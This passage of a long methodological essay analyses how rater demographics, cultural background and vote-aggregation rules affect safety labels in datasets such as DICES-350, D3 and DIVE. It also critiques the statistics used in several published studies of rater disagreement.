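One way to check for this is to compare cross-group cohesion with the square root of the product of the two in-group cohesions, which is √(0.64 × 0.36) = 0.48 in the example. The two values are equal when the groups differ only in how consistent they are, and cross-group cohesion is lower when the groups also object to different replies. Wong and colleagues' framework includes a normalized version of XRR for comparing two sets of ratings, but GRASP uses the unnormalized version.

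In DICES-350, men agreed with one another slightly more (0.187) than women did (0.160). If the two groups differed only in consistency, agreement between them would be 0.173. The actual figure is 0.175, so there is no sign that men and women objected to different replies.

The same check on White men is rougher, because Prabhakaran and colleagues don't report how well the other raters agreed among themselves. Based on the figures for men and women, alpha for the whole panel is about 0.17. If White men differed from other raters only in being more consistent, their cross-group cohesion would be about 0.19, but it was 0.173. The gap could reflect a somewhat distinct view, but in the permutation test a cross-group figure of 0.173 was not unusual for a group of nine people.

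### White raters voted differently

For each conversation, Prabhakaran and colleagues also took the most common verdict in a group and the most common verdict among everyone else, then calculated alpha between the two lists. This is closer to how a company makes labels, because it compares the results of votes instead of pairs of individuals.

| Group compared with everyone else | Raters | Agreement between the two votes |
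|---|---|---|
| White | 25 | 0.552 |
| Multiracial | 13 | 0.592 |
| Asian | 21 | 0.740 |
| Latine | 22 | 0.747 |
| Black | 23 | 0.796 |
| Men (compared with women) | 47 | 0.800 |

Smaller groups tend to score lower because a few people can change the result of their vote. White raters had the lowest score despite being the largest racial group, and theirs is the only score in this comparison that remains statistically significant after the correction. If about a third of the winning labels were "unsafe", an alpha of 0.552 would mean that White raters and everyone else chose different labels for about 20% of the conversations. Men and women would differ on about 9%.

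Age is an unlikely explanation, although most of the White raters were Gen X or older. Agreement between that age group's vote and everyone else's was 0.731, which was not significantly low.

The Group Association Index does not show this result. White raters overall had an index of 0.908, which was not significant. White women and White men affected it in opposite directions, and an index based on pairs of people gives no extra weight to conversations with close votes, where even a small difference in strictness can change the label. The voting comparison is more useful than the index for judging how recruitment affects labels, and it deserves more attention than Prabhakaran and colleagues gave it.

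### Why the regression found an age effect

Homan and colleagues reported a strong effect of age and little effect of race alone. GRASP found no significant index for any age band, and all its significant results involved race. Both can be right because Homan and colleagues' regression estimates how often a group answers "unsafe", while GRASP's index measures how similar the answers within a group are.

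Suppose two groups rate four replies, and everyone within a group gives the same answers.

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 | Share called unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | unsafe | unsafe | safe | safe | 50% |
| Group B | safe | safe | unsafe | unsafe | 50% |

The groups are equally strict but disagree on every reply. A regression that estimates only each group's average strictness would find no difference between them. In GRASP, in-group cohesion is 1 and cross-group cohesion is −1, as far apart as they can be. (The index itself would be −1, which looks like a lack of group identity, so it is worth checking both parts of the ratio.)

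Groups can also differ in strictness with little effect on agreement. Suppose 30% of older raters and 40% of younger raters call each reply unsafe. Two older raters then disagree about a reply 42% of the time and two younger raters 48%, an average of 45%. An older and a younger rater disagree 46% of the time, so the ten-point gap in strictness adds only one point of disagreement.

When raters can answer only "safe" or "unsafe", disagreement between two groups exceeds the average disagreement within them by the squared gap in their unsafe rates, averaged over the replies. The regression's estimates for White men are 17% for Gen Z and 6% for the oldest age band. That 11-point gap would add only about 1.2 points of disagreement, which an index based on agreement would easily miss. In the four-reply example, the gaps of 100 points in opposite directions cancel out when averaged, but their squares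 do not.

A null result from GRASP is weak evidence against the age effect. The effect may still not be real, since the regression's age result has problems of its own.

A regression could answer both questions if it included a term that let the gap between racial groups vary from conversation to conversation. Homan and colleagues describe such a term, but none of the models they report includes it. Unlike GRASP, a model with this term could test whether racial groups object to different replies while holding age and gender constant.

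### Offensive posts in 21 countries

Prabhakaran and colleagues' second dataset, *D3CODE*, gave quite different results. To build it, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people from eight world regions to rate 4,554 English-language comments for offensiveness. Each person rated 40 items, including five obviously inoffensive ones as an attention check, and at least three people from every region rated each comment. The researchers chose about half the comments because earlier raters had tended to disagree about them.

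In D3, the clearest results were for region. The index was 1.361 for sub-Saharan Africa, 1.307 for North America and 1.222 for Western Europe, and all three remained significant after the correction. Age also had significant results in D3, though it had none in DICES-350. The index was 1.068 for raters aged 18 to 30 and 0.850 for those aged 30 to 50.

Sample size may explain the difference in age results as much as the task does. D3 had about 2,000 raters aged 18 to 30, enough to distinguish an index of 1.068 from chance. Men in DICES-350 had almost the same index, 1.071, but there were only 47 of them.

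Some of the highest values in D3 are very uncertain. Raters who gave a gender other than man or woman had an index of 2.172, and Prabhakaran and colleagues conclude that projects should prioritize recruiting nonbinary raters. But this group had only 41 people, and each batch of about 35 comments was rated by a different set of people. If Google assigned raters to batches at random, only about six pairs of these 41 people would have rated the same comments. The result was also not significant after the correction. This figure is therefore weak evidence for prioritizing nonbinary raters, though there may be other good reasons to recruit them.

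Raters over 50 in the "Sinosphere", a region that includes China, had the highest index, 2.225, and it remained significant after the correction. Their in-group cohesion was unremarkable, at 0.137. The index is high mainly because their agreement with everyone else was only 0.061, and dividing by a number that close to zero turns a small difference into a large ratio.

The index can also fail to show that a group differs from others. Sinosphere raters of all ages had significantly low agreement both with outsiders and with one another, but their index was 1.002, which by itself suggests that region made no difference. They may have held varied views, or some may have found the English comments harder to interpret. Participants had to report that they read and wrote English well, but Davani and colleagues did not test their English.

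Regional differences may partly reflect differences in values. Davani and colleagues sorted participants into six clusters by their answers to a 36-item questionnaire on moral values. One cluster had an index of 1.46, higher than any region. Most of the others were close to 1, and one was 0.75, so region was still the more consistent way to divide the raters.

### Choosing which attributes to recruit for

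Prabhakaran and colleagues propose a Diversity Sensitivity Index to help projects decide whom to recruit. The index for an attribute is the highest Group Association Index among that attribute's groups. In DICES-350, the index was 1.052 for age, 1.071 for gender, 1.139 for race and 1.262 for race and gender combined. They conclude that a project like this one should prioritize race and gender, and that age may matter less.

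Taking the highest value favors attributes that divide people into many small groups. Race and gender together make ten groups of four to 16 people, while gender alone makes two large ones. Even if the 104 raters' answers differed only by random mistakes, the highest of ten small-group values would usually exceed the higher of two large-group values. The measure also ignores groups with an index below 1, such as Asian women, whose index of 0.540 may be a sign that the project needs finer categories.

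Prabhakaran and colleagues did not test combinations of race and age in DICES-350 because some groups were too small, but they acknowledge that such combinations might matter. In a later study of AI-generated images, Rastogi and colleagues found an index of 1.03 for Gen Z raters overall but 1.38 for Black Gen Z raters. It would therefore be premature to drop age from a recruitment plan based on the DICES-350 results, especially if the goal is an accurate overall rate of "unsafe" labels, which the index hardly measures.

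The groups that stand out also change with the task. In *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), which also covers images, Black raters had an index of 1.117, which remained significant after correction, while Latine raters had 0.992. White women had 1.14, compared with 0.752 in DICES-350. A project therefore can't copy its list of priority groups from an earlier one. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest having a broad panel rate an early batch of items, then using the results to choose the attributes for the rest. This is sensible if the first panel has enough people in each group, but DICES-350 often had too few.

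In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) recommend multilevel regression, the kind Homan and colleagues used, because agreement measures need many raters in every group. They grouped countries into cultural zones using an international survey of values. On D3, adding cultural zone to a model reduced the unexplained variation between raters by 5.2%, compared with 0.8% for age and gender. They advise recruiting raters by cultural background as well as by age, gender and ethnicity, with cultural background based on the country where a person was born or has lived longest.

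Their models estimate only average differences in strictness, so they would not detect the disagreement in the four-reply example, but they help to show how much recruiting raters by category can achieve. In DICES-990, age, gender and ethnicity together accounted for 7.4% of the variation in strictness between raters, and cultural zone accounted for 7.6%. With either set of categories, over 90% of the variation was between raters in the same categories.

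## How well demographics predict an individual's rating

A real difference between groups can be nearly useless for predicting what one member will do. Suppose 45% of younger raters and 25% of older raters call a reply unsafe, and the pool has equal numbers of each. The best guess for any rater is "safe", which is right 65% of the time. Knowing the rater's age doesn't improve that accuracy, because most raters in both groups call the reply safe. Age does slightly improve probability forecasts. Forecasting a 45% chance of "unsafe" for younger raters and 25% for older raters, instead of 35% for everyone, cuts the average squared error by about 4%.

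Demographics help more than usual in predicting ratings of the "lynching tree" exchange, because the gap between White raters and everyone else was large enough to change the best guess for White raters. Of the 104 raters, 61 called the reply unsafe, so guessing "unsafe" for everyone is right 59% of the time. Guessing "not unsafe" for White raters and "unsafe" for everyone else raises this to 65%.

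Researchers run the same test on a whole dataset by training a model on some of the ratings and checking whether demographics help it predict the rest. The result depends heavily on whether the training data includes other ratings by the people whose ratings are being predicted.

### A model built around demographics

*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) measures how much raters agreed in five datasets, including DICES-350, and uses a regression to estimate how strongly demographics predicted their ratings.

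| Dataset | Krippendorff's alpha | Strongest attribute and its coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot safety (DICES-350) | 0.241 | race, 0.56 |
| Toxicity of online comments | 0.272 | age, 2.06 |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 0.287 | age, 1.35 |
| Doctors' communication with patients | 0.287 | age, 2.53 |
| Politeness of emails | 0.440 | race, 1.43 |

DICES had the lowest agreement and the weakest demographic signal. Its alpha is still higher than the roughly 0.17 implied by the GRASP figures, perhaps because Xu and colleagues included all 123 raters and treated the answers as a scale from 1 to 3, with "unsure" in the middle.

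The coefficients are hard to compare across datasets. The other four datasets use five-point scales, which allow larger differences, but the DICES figure would still be the lowest if it were doubled. A gap of 2.5 points between typical age groups on a five-point scale is implausible, so the larger coefficients may reflect very small groups or several categories added together. DICES has fewer categories than the others.

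The DEM-MoE model contains several small networks called experts. It receives the conversation, a learned summary of the individual rater's habits and another of the rater's demographics. A gate scores the experts for that combination, picks the two or three highest-scoring ones and blends their outputs into a predicted rating. This design is meant to let different experts specialize in different groups of raters.

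DEM-MoE beat the other models on toxicity, and for most groups on offensiveness and doctors' communication. On DICES it did worse than a fine-tuned Llama model that received the rater's demographics as text. The Llama model's predictions were off by about 0.63 on the three-point scale. Based on the panel's overall split of verdicts, always guessing "safe" would be off by about 0.72, so even the best model was only slightly better than that guess. DEM-MoE's experts also did not specialize on DICES, where the same two handled most ratings from every group.

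An appendix to the same paper reports that DEM-MoE's gains were "most notable" on DICES. That result comes from comparing predicted and actual ratings averaged over all the raters of a conversation. A model can predict the average well without correctly predicting which raters will object, so the two results are compatible.

Xu and colleagues also added artificial ratings from language models that played raters with given demographics. The added ratings improved the DICES predictions, but randomly chosen personas helped more than personas selected to represent distinct clusters of raters.

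### Familiar raters and strangers

DEM-MoE learns about individuals as well as groups, and 85% of the raters in its DICES test set had also appeared in training, so its scores can't show what demographics contribute on their own. In a cleaner test, reported in *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on DICES-350 with four kinds of input: the conversation alone, with the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), with the rater's ID number, or with both.

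The researchers first tested the models on 70 new conversations, using raters who were already in the training data. Demographics improved the predictions somewhat, and the rater's ID improved them much more. Adding demographics to a model that had the ID made no substantial difference. They then trained on 86 raters and tested on 25 others. For these new raters, demographics gave almost no improvement over the conversation alone.

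Demographics helped in the first test mainly because they let the model identify individual raters. The 123 raters have 48 demographic profiles, and only six people share the most common one. Only one rater is a White millennial woman with a college degree, so her profile identifies her. If she is strict, the model learns to predict strict ratings for that profile, which doesn't help it predict how another woman with the same profile would rate. When the researchers separated the raters by how common their profiles were, they found the largest gains for people with unique profiles and no consistent gain for those with common ones.

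The model learned from only 86 people, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of race. The published confidence intervals come from training the model 30 times and don't reflect how much the result would change with a different set of 25 test raters. But the other four datasets, including one with more than 1,000 training raters, gave the same result, so the small size of DICES probably doesn't fully explain it.

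The profile counts also help with the conflicting age totals for DICES-350. They show at least 15 White Gen Z raters among the 123 recruits. Prabhakaran and colleagues list only five among the 104 who remained, and Google removed only five White raters, so their count allows for at most ten White Gen Z recruits. Oesterling and colleagues also describe Gen Z as the largest age group. Most White raters on the panel were therefore probably young, rather than Gen X or older as listed in the GRASP breakdown. Any conclusion that relies on that breakdown by age needs rechecking.

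### Habits and moral values

These results support the broader objection that demographic categories predict a person's ratings less well than their past behavior or values do. The evidence is stronger for past behavior than for values.

*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) used 111,780 toxicity ratings by 5,002 Americans. The basic model had a separate output layer for each rater, trained on that person's ratings. A second version added layers shared by everyone of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. A third kept those layers but assigned raters to groups at random, to control for the model's extra size.

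Models that used raters' real demographic groups predicted individual ratings no better than models that used random groups. For women, the basic model scored 62.23 on a measure that weights toxic and non-toxic ratings equally, the model with real gender groups scored 62.25, and the model with random groups scored 62.41. None of the differences between models was statistically significant for any group.

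The paper's title refers to the mistake of assuming that what holds for a group on average holds for each member. Orlikowski and colleagues' model had less need of a group average because it already had about 17 ratings from a typical person. They still accept that group averages can serve as a starting point for predicting individuals, and suggest that combinations of attributes, or comments about the groups themselves, might give different results.

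*Beyond Demographics* cites a study that favors demographics over individual habits. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein found that adding demographics to the text improved predictions, while adding rater IDs made them worse than using text alone. A rater ID helps only if the model can learn enough about that rater.

For values, a frequently cited source is Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* They didn't study safety labels. They took answers to the World Values Survey, which covers religion, politics, trust and similar subjects, and asked language models to predict a person's remaining answers from some of the others. GPT-4o's results for 800 people were:

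| What GPT-4o knew about the person | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.8% |
| Demographics only | 60.3% |
| 50 statements of the person's values | 60.6% |
| 200 statements of the person's values | 63.5% |

Demographics did about as well as 50 value statements, which only weakly supports the claim that values are much more informative. However, GPT-4o made poor use of all the information it received. Guessing the most common answer worldwide would have been right 65.0% of the time. A simple method that took the majority view of the people with the most similar answers reached 73.7%, so the value statements contained far more information than GPT-4o used. The fair comparison would be an equivalent method using demographics alone, which Jiang and colleagues don't report.

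*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023), by Davani and colleagues at Google, came closer to safety labeling. It draws on the raters behind D3, who completed the questionnaire on moral values after rating the comments. Saakyan and colleagues cite it as evidence that moral values predict safety labels better than demographics do. But the raters judged comments, not chatbot replies, and because they completed the questionnaire second, rating 40 comments for offensiveness could have affected their answers about morality. DICES has no questionnaire on values, so nobody can run the same comparison on it.

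### Why recruit by demographics anyway

Saakyan and colleagues accept that habits and values may predict ratings better than demographics do, but reply that measuring them is costly and hard to scale, and that demographics remain a useful proxy. The cost is clearest for habits. In the DICES test, each rater's ID was useful because the model had been given that person's answers to 244 conversations, about eight hours of work at the panel's median pace. A project doesn't have those answers when it is choosing whom to hire. A short trial task would be cheaper, though still more expensive than a few questions on a form. The toxicity experiment suggests that about 17 ratings already give a model much useful information about a rater.

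Demographics can also matter when recruiting a panel even if they predict individual ratings poorly. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another would call a reply unsafe. Knowing a rater's group would let you guess that person's answer correctly only 60% of the time. But the majority of a 101-person panel would call the reply unsafe about 98% of the time if the panel came from the first group, and about 2% of the time if it came from the second. In a large panel, individual differences largely cancel out but the difference between groups remains. The prediction tests are therefore a good reason not to assume that one rater represents a group, but they are weak grounds for ignoring the panel's demographic makeup.

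However, demographics are a usable proxy only if the groups differ in how they rate the chatbot replies being labeled. A project that recruits by the wrong attribute spends money balancing its rater pool in a way that doesn't affect its labels.

### Rules learned from each group's majority

To find the kinds of replies that divide groups, Oesterling and colleagues fitted rules to the majority label within each DICES-350 group. A language model first marked which concepts appeared in each conversation, such as "user: asks for advice" or "model: changing the subject". The rules combined these concepts with "and", and a conversation counted as unsafe if any rule matched. Comparing two groups' rules shows which ones belong to only one group.

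The rule behind the millennials' objection to the flat-Earth conversation had three parts: false claims presented as true, a kind and empathetic chatbot, and a change of subject. The list of rules for Gen X and older raters had no such rule.

A rule for college-educated raters is less convincing. It required a conversation to include false claims, manipulative or coordinated misinformation, a user discussing a possible action, and a chatbot refusing to answer. It matched a conversation in which the chatbot apparently recommended tea for a cough. College-educated raters labeled that conversation unsafe, while raters with no more than a high school education labeled it safe. Suggesting tea is neither a refusal nor coordinated misinformation, so the rule poorly explains why the groups disagreed.

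Oesterling and colleagues took the conversations that one group called unsafe and another called safe, and counted how many matched a rule unique to the first group but no rule that both groups shared. The unique rules generally accounted for these disagreements, though less so for White raters. This result partly follows from the method, because the rules had been fitted to those same groups' labels. They also tested how stable a simpler version of the models was by resampling conversations, but not raters. Resampling raters would have shown whether another set of millennials would produce the same rules.

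The paper explicitly makes no claim that demographic identity causes differences in safety values or in how people label. It presents the rules as descriptions that point to areas needing closer attention, and acknowledges that the method shows what raters disagree about but not why. A group's rules describe only its majority. If 55% of millennials call a reply unsafe, a rule that correctly predicts the group's majority label is still wrong about the other 45%.

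### Recruiting by cultural values

The cultural zones that Saakyan and colleagues recommend are a compromise that uses the average values of a rater's country in place of the rater's own. The zones come from a map by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, who used the World Values Survey to place countries on two axes: from traditional to secular values, and from a focus on survival to a focus on self-expression. Countries close together on the map form a zone.

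A search of 1,062 candidate records found only eight safety datasets that recorded both demographics and geography. Adding cultural zone to a regression on age, gender and, where available, ethnicity improved it in six of the eight. In DICES-990, the improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.005), and cultural zone accounted for 6.5% of the variation between raters that demographics had left unexplained.

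However, DICES-990 has raters only in the United States and India, so any classification that separated the two countries would have produced the same result as "cultural zone". Datasets with many countries, such as D3, provide better evidence that values matter.

Saakyan and colleagues also estimated how many replies a culturally narrow panel would mislabel. They divided the map into quadrants and called an item culturally sensitive if a majority of raters would probably judge it unsafe in exactly one quadrant. In DICES-990, 130 of the 990 conversations (13.1%) qualified. That quadrant was the one containing India in 107 conversations and the one containing the United States in the other 23.

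The threshold for "probably" is low. For each quadrant, the method estimates the chance that a majority of such raters would call the reply unsafe. It then multiplies one quadrant's chance of an "unsafe" majority by the other's chance of not having one, and flags the reply if the result exceeds 0.5. With 26 raters from each country, 14 "unsafe" votes in one and 11 in the other are enough (0.65 × 0.78 = 0.51). If raters overall in both countries were evenly split on a reply, the method would still flag it about 32% of the time by chance.

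Some of the 130 conversations are therefore probably false alarms. But chance alone should produce about as many false alarms in each direction, so the split of 107 to 23 suggests that Indian raters did answer "yes" more often, whether because of different values or more stray clicks. With a stricter threshold of 0.7, the share of sensitive items across all the datasets falls from roughly 10% to about 3%.

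Saakyan and colleagues suggest keeping costs down by using a language model to choose which items to send to a culturally varied panel. They advise against replacing the panel with models, because the four they tested could not reliably predict each quadrant's judgments.

Cultural zone is still a group average, so it shares the main weakness of demographics. An Indian rater may have values closer to those of a typical American than to those of a typical Indian. Cultural zone is also of little use to a project that recruits in only one country. All of LaMDA's raters were in the United States, so grouping them by country of residence would have put them all in the same zone. Google would have had to ask them where they grew up or what their values were.

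## How a different rater pool would change the labels

A difference between groups affects a filter like LaMDA's only if it changes the labels that the filter learns from. Suppose a share p of the pool would call a reply unsafe, and three raters drawn at random vote on it. The reply passes if none of them objects, which has a chance of (1 − p)³, or if exactly one does. Each rater has a chance of p(1 − p)² of being the only objector, and there are three raters, so:

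chance of passing = (1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)²

### One reply, several pools

On the DICES-350 panel, 36% of White raters and 70% of Black raters called the "lynching tree" reply unsafe. Under a majority vote of three raters, the reply would pass about 70% of the time if all three came from the White group (0.64³ + 3 × 0.36 × 0.64²) and about 22% of the time if all three came from the Black group.

Realistic changes in recruitment have a much smaller effect. The table shows pools that contain only these two groups.

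| Black share of the pool | Share of the pool that objects | Chance that the reply passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36% | 70% |
| 13% | 40% | 64% |
| 27% | 45% | 57% |
| 50% | 53% | 46% |
| 100% | 70% | 22% |

Black people make up roughly 13% of the US population, but they made up 27% of LaMDA's rater pool. Raising their share of the pool from 13% to 27% lowers the reply's chance of passing by only seven points. The reply would still pass more often than not until their share reached 41%.

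Proportional recruitment gives a minority its share of the votes, but the majority can still outvote it. Reserving a seat on each panel for a minority rater doesn't help much. If every panel of three had exactly one Black rater, the reply would pass 55% of the time, compared with 54% for random panels from a pool that is one-third Black.

The formula simplifies LaMDA's rule in two ways. It treats safety as one combined objective, whereas LaMDA counted votes on each objective separately. Counting votes separately would let the reply pass more often. The formula also ignores "maybe" answers, which LaMDA counted against a reply. Counting them would make the reply pass less often. The inputs are rough because they come from 25 White and 23 Black raters. Allowing for sampling error, the chance of passing could be from 42% to 89% with White raters and from 7% to 51% with Black raters.

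For most replies, the chance of passing would probably change less than for this one, which Homan and colleagues picked as an illustration. A small change in p changes the chance of passing by about 6p(1 − p) times that amount, and this multiplier is at most 1.5. If two groups differ by ten points on a reply, raising one group's share of the pool from 13% to 27% changes p by 1.4 points and the chance of passing by at most 2.1 points.

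### Simulated panels for AI-generated images

Rastogi and colleagues used real ratings to test the effect of the rater pool in their July 2025 study of AI-generated images. Their DIVE dataset has 637 raters and 1,000 images, each paired with the prompt that produced it. They report 35,164 evaluations in one place and 31,980 in another. The difference is almost exactly five per rater, and the study included five attention checks, so the lower figure is probably the number of ratings of the 1,000 images.

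Raters scored how harmful each image was on a five-point scale. To compare a group with everyone else, the researchers drew five ratings of an image from the group and five from the other raters. They averaged each set and labeled the image unsafe for that set if the average was above a threshold. They repeated this 100 times and listed the images that the group flagged and the others passed in at least half of the draws.

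The South Asian, Latinx and Black rater groups each flagged 24 to 28 of the 450 images in the "bias" category (5% to 6%) that other raters marked safe. White raters marked safe 17 bias images that the other raters flagged. The three age groups differed little on violent or sexually explicit images, but Gen Z raters flagged more bias images than older raters.

The 100 repetitions make these results look more stable than they are. Each ethnic group gave only about six ratings per image, so every draw of five reused mostly the same people. The simulation can't show whether six other South Asian raters would have flagged the same images. In a simplified version with yes-or-no votes, an image that split every group evenly would still appear on a given group's list more than 10% of the time. Running the simulation on random groups of the same size, as GRASP's permutation test does, would show how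 many of the 24 to 28 images would be expected by chance.

The general result should carry over to conversations, because any small panel's verdict can depend on who is on it. But the 5% to 6% figure doesn't, partly because Rastogi and colleagues deliberately chose images that had divided earlier raters. In 53% of DIVE's images, two to four of six earlier judgments were "unsafe", compared with 17% in the collection they came from. The researchers also averaged scores, so one strong objection could outweigh several mild ones, whereas LaMDA's vote counted every objection equally.

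The kind of harm also differs. Many of the bias images came from innocuous prompts such as "a group of typical scientists", where any stereotype is in the image. A chatbot usually has to put a stereotype into words, which may make it easier or harder to notice. The ethnic categories differ too, since DIVE's "South Asian" group includes Southeast Asian raters and its "East Asian" group includes Middle Eastern raters, while the DICES-350 breakdown has a single "Asian" group.

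A panel that flags more images is also not necessarily more accurate. Trained policy raters and two automatic safety classifiers all passed 307 of the 450 bias images. Rastogi and colleagues use the diverse panel's judgments as the reference, so they count its objection to any of these images as a miss by the others, though it could equally be a false alarm by the panel. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the policy raters' training from that of their backgrounds, because they had no demographic data on those raters.

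### More raters and a lower bar

Having more people rate each reply helps a minority only if the aggregation rule changes too. The table applies four rules to the "lynching tree" reply, with raters from the pool that is 27% Black, and to a harmless reply that each rater has a 5% chance of flagging by mistake.

| Objections needed for an "unsafe" label | "Lynching tree" reply passes | Harmless reply fails |
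|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 57% | 0.7% |
| 1 of 3 | 16% | 14% |
| 8 of 15 | 65% | under 0.1% |
| 5 of 15 | 12% | under 0.1% |

With three raters, failing a reply whenever one of them objects catches the harmful reply but also fails one harmless reply in seven. With 15 raters, a developer can require five objections, which catches the harmful reply more often and fails fewer harmless ones.

However, this rule lets a third of the panel veto a reply, whether they are mistaken or have noticed a harm that others miss. Suppose 35% of raters reject a correct statement that a vaccine is safe. The two-of-three rule would label it unsafe 28% of the time, and the five-of-15 rule would do so 65% of the time.

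A panel of 15 raters costs five times as much as a panel of three. On the same budget, Google could have labeled about 9,700 of LaMDA's replies instead of 48,348, and the classifier would have learned from fewer kinds of conversation.

*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) makes the strongest case for spending a labeling budget on more items rather than more labels per item. Dorner and Hardt prove that, with a large enough budget, the best way to find the more accurate of two yes-or-no classifiers is to collect one label per item. Mistaken labels shrink the measured gap between the classifiers. Taking the majority of three labels per item removes some of those mistakes and widens the gap by a factor of at most 1.5. Labeling three times as many items instead helps more, because it improves precision by a factor of √3, or about 1.73.

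Their proof assumes that the correct label is whatever a majority of the whole crowd would choose. If 30% of the crowd objects to a reply, those objections count as errors. The proof is therefore a good argument against paying for repeated labels to estimate the majority view, but it has no bearing on whether the majority view is the right target. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) also favors more items, since rating every document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. But that study had only three ratings per item, so it couldn't test panels as large as those in DICES.

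### When the spread of opinion matters

The best split changes when the goal is to match the full range of human answers. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) fitted a statistical model to the votes in DICES-350 and several other datasets. They simulated two AI systems, one that answered as people do and one with random noise added, and looked for the smallest number of ratings needed to reliably identify the better one.

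For DICES, comparing the systems by majority vote took 1,000 ratings and worked best with one rater per conversation, while comparing them by the full spread of votes took 500 ratings and worked best with 80. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a summary for Google, concludes that the usual three to five raters are often too few, that reliable results often need more than ten, and that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough.

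Assigning many raters to each conversation leaves few conversations to test. With 500 ratings and 80 raters per conversation, a developer would test the systems on about six conversations. That number can be enough in a simulation where one system is slightly worse on everything. But a real chatbot might go wrong only when someone asks for medical advice, and six conversations might not include such a request. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one kind of noise and did not check their results by collecting new ratings.

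The recommended numbers also depend on the simulation. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled the DICES votes and kept track of which rater gave each one. In this simulation, comparing systems by majority vote took 5,000 ratings and worked best with 40 raters per conversation, instead of 1,000 ratings and one rater. A version that ignored rater identities gave the same two numbers, so tracking raters doesn't explain the increase. But tracking them raised the p-value from 0.019 to 0.045, which means that simulations that treat every vote as independent overstate the strength of a dataset's evidence.

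A developer could save money by using large panels only for replies likely to divide people. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) recommends this, but also finds that items on which people take opposite sides are the hardest to predict. Models often underestimate the disagreement on these items, so a developer could easily assign too few raters to the replies that most need a large panel.

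### More people, and people from particular groups

Homan and colleagues advise spreading ratings over more people, which makes a group's estimated average more precise. Suppose a project collects 3,500 ratings from one group, whose members' "unsafe" rates have a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error of the group's estimated average is 6.3 points if ten people rate 350 conversations each, and 2.4 points if 70 people rate 50 each. Shorter sessions also reduce fatigue. DIVE's raters took 37 minutes on average, while a typical DICES-350 rater spent nearly 12 hours.

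Adding raters means more recruiting, instruction and checking. DIVE paid each rater $22.50 for about 50 images, or roughly 45 cents per image, excluding those costs. Fifty answers per rater also give less evidence than 350 for judging whether an unusually strict rater is careless or sincere. When raters label different conversations, fewer pairs of raters share the same items, so agreement within small groups is harder to measure.

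Recruiting by group ensures that a pool includes people it would otherwise miss, such as the older raters who were scarce in LaMDA's pool. The main objection is that members of a group disagree a great deal with one another. Movva and colleagues found substantial idiosyncratic variation in DICES-350, and demographics were little help in predicting a new rater's judgments in the prediction tests, so a project that fills its quotas may still know little about its raters' views.

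Recruiting a group beyond its share of the population can change more labels, but it gives that group's members extra weight. In the two-group example, the pool had to be 41% Black to make the outcome even. To justify that share, a developer needs a reason other than making the pool resemble the public, such as that a remark about lynching threatens Black users more than others. That reason wouldn't justify using the same pool for a conversation about car repairs.

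### Assigning raters by topic

Google researchers tested a way of giving different groups extra weight on different topics. Parrish, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity-Aware Annotation for Conversational AI Safety*, simulated it with the DICES-350 votes:

1. Pick 50 conversations as a pilot and use the whole panel's ratings of them.
2. For each type of harm, such as racial or medical, find the demographic group that most often answered "unsafe".
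3. For each of the other 300 conversations, draw five raters, at least three of them from the group found for that type of harm.
4. Flag the conversation if any of the five called it unsafe.

They repeated this 1,000 times and compared it with drawing five raters at random. They counted a conversation as unsafe if at least 10% of the whole panel had said so. Raters assigned by topic caught 83.0% of the unsafe conversations, compared with 79.5% for random raters. Precision, the share of flagged conversations that were unsafe by this standard, barely changed (96.3%, down from 96.5%).

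Assigning raters by topic took 7,500 ratings, about 18% of the 42,000 in the full dataset, and 6,000 of those went to the pilot. The random panels it outperformed needed only 1,500. A fairer comparison would use some of the pilot's ratings to make the random panels larger. Based on the spread of votes that Pandita and colleagues fitted to DICES, five random raters would flag about 78% of conversations, close to the 76% in the simulation, and six would flag about 82%. Adding one random rater would thus raise the share flagged by about four percentage points, slightly more than the 3.5 points gained by assigning raters by topic. The extra rater would also use fewer ratings than the pilot in any project with fewer than about 6,000 conversations to label. In a larger project, the pilot could be the more efficient choice if its results held up.

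A pilot of 50 conversations is a weak basis for choosing a rater group. Religious harms appear in 3.6% of DICES-350, so a typical pilot would include about two conversations with them, and the group that rates those two most strictly might not be the strictest on religious harms in general. A language model may not be able to choose the group either. Movva and colleagues found that GPT-4 could not predict when one demographic group would find a conversation more unsafe than another.

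The biggest problem is the standard of correctness. The 10% threshold makes 92% of the conversations unsafe, so flagging every conversation would catch all the unsafe ones with 92% precision. Parrish and colleagues also tried a 15% threshold, which made 80% of the conversations unsafe, and found a similar gain. But stray ticks on DICES-350's 16-question form could push a harmless reply past the 10% threshold. They also count about 120 raters, which suggests that they included most of the 19 whom Google had removed as unreliable.

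With a standard this low, almost any method that picks stricter raters will appear to find more harm, so it is unsurprising that the simulation produced more objections by choosing the group that objects most. This doesn't show that the additional flagged conversations would have hurt anyone. To test that, Parrish and colleagues would need a standard that didn't come from the same panel's votes, such as evidence of harm to users or a careful review of each objection. They favored catching unsafe replies over avoiding false alarms, and they acknowledge that other tasks may call for a different choice. For medical misinformation, they suggest that experts' judgments may matter more than other raters'.

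### Keeping the votes

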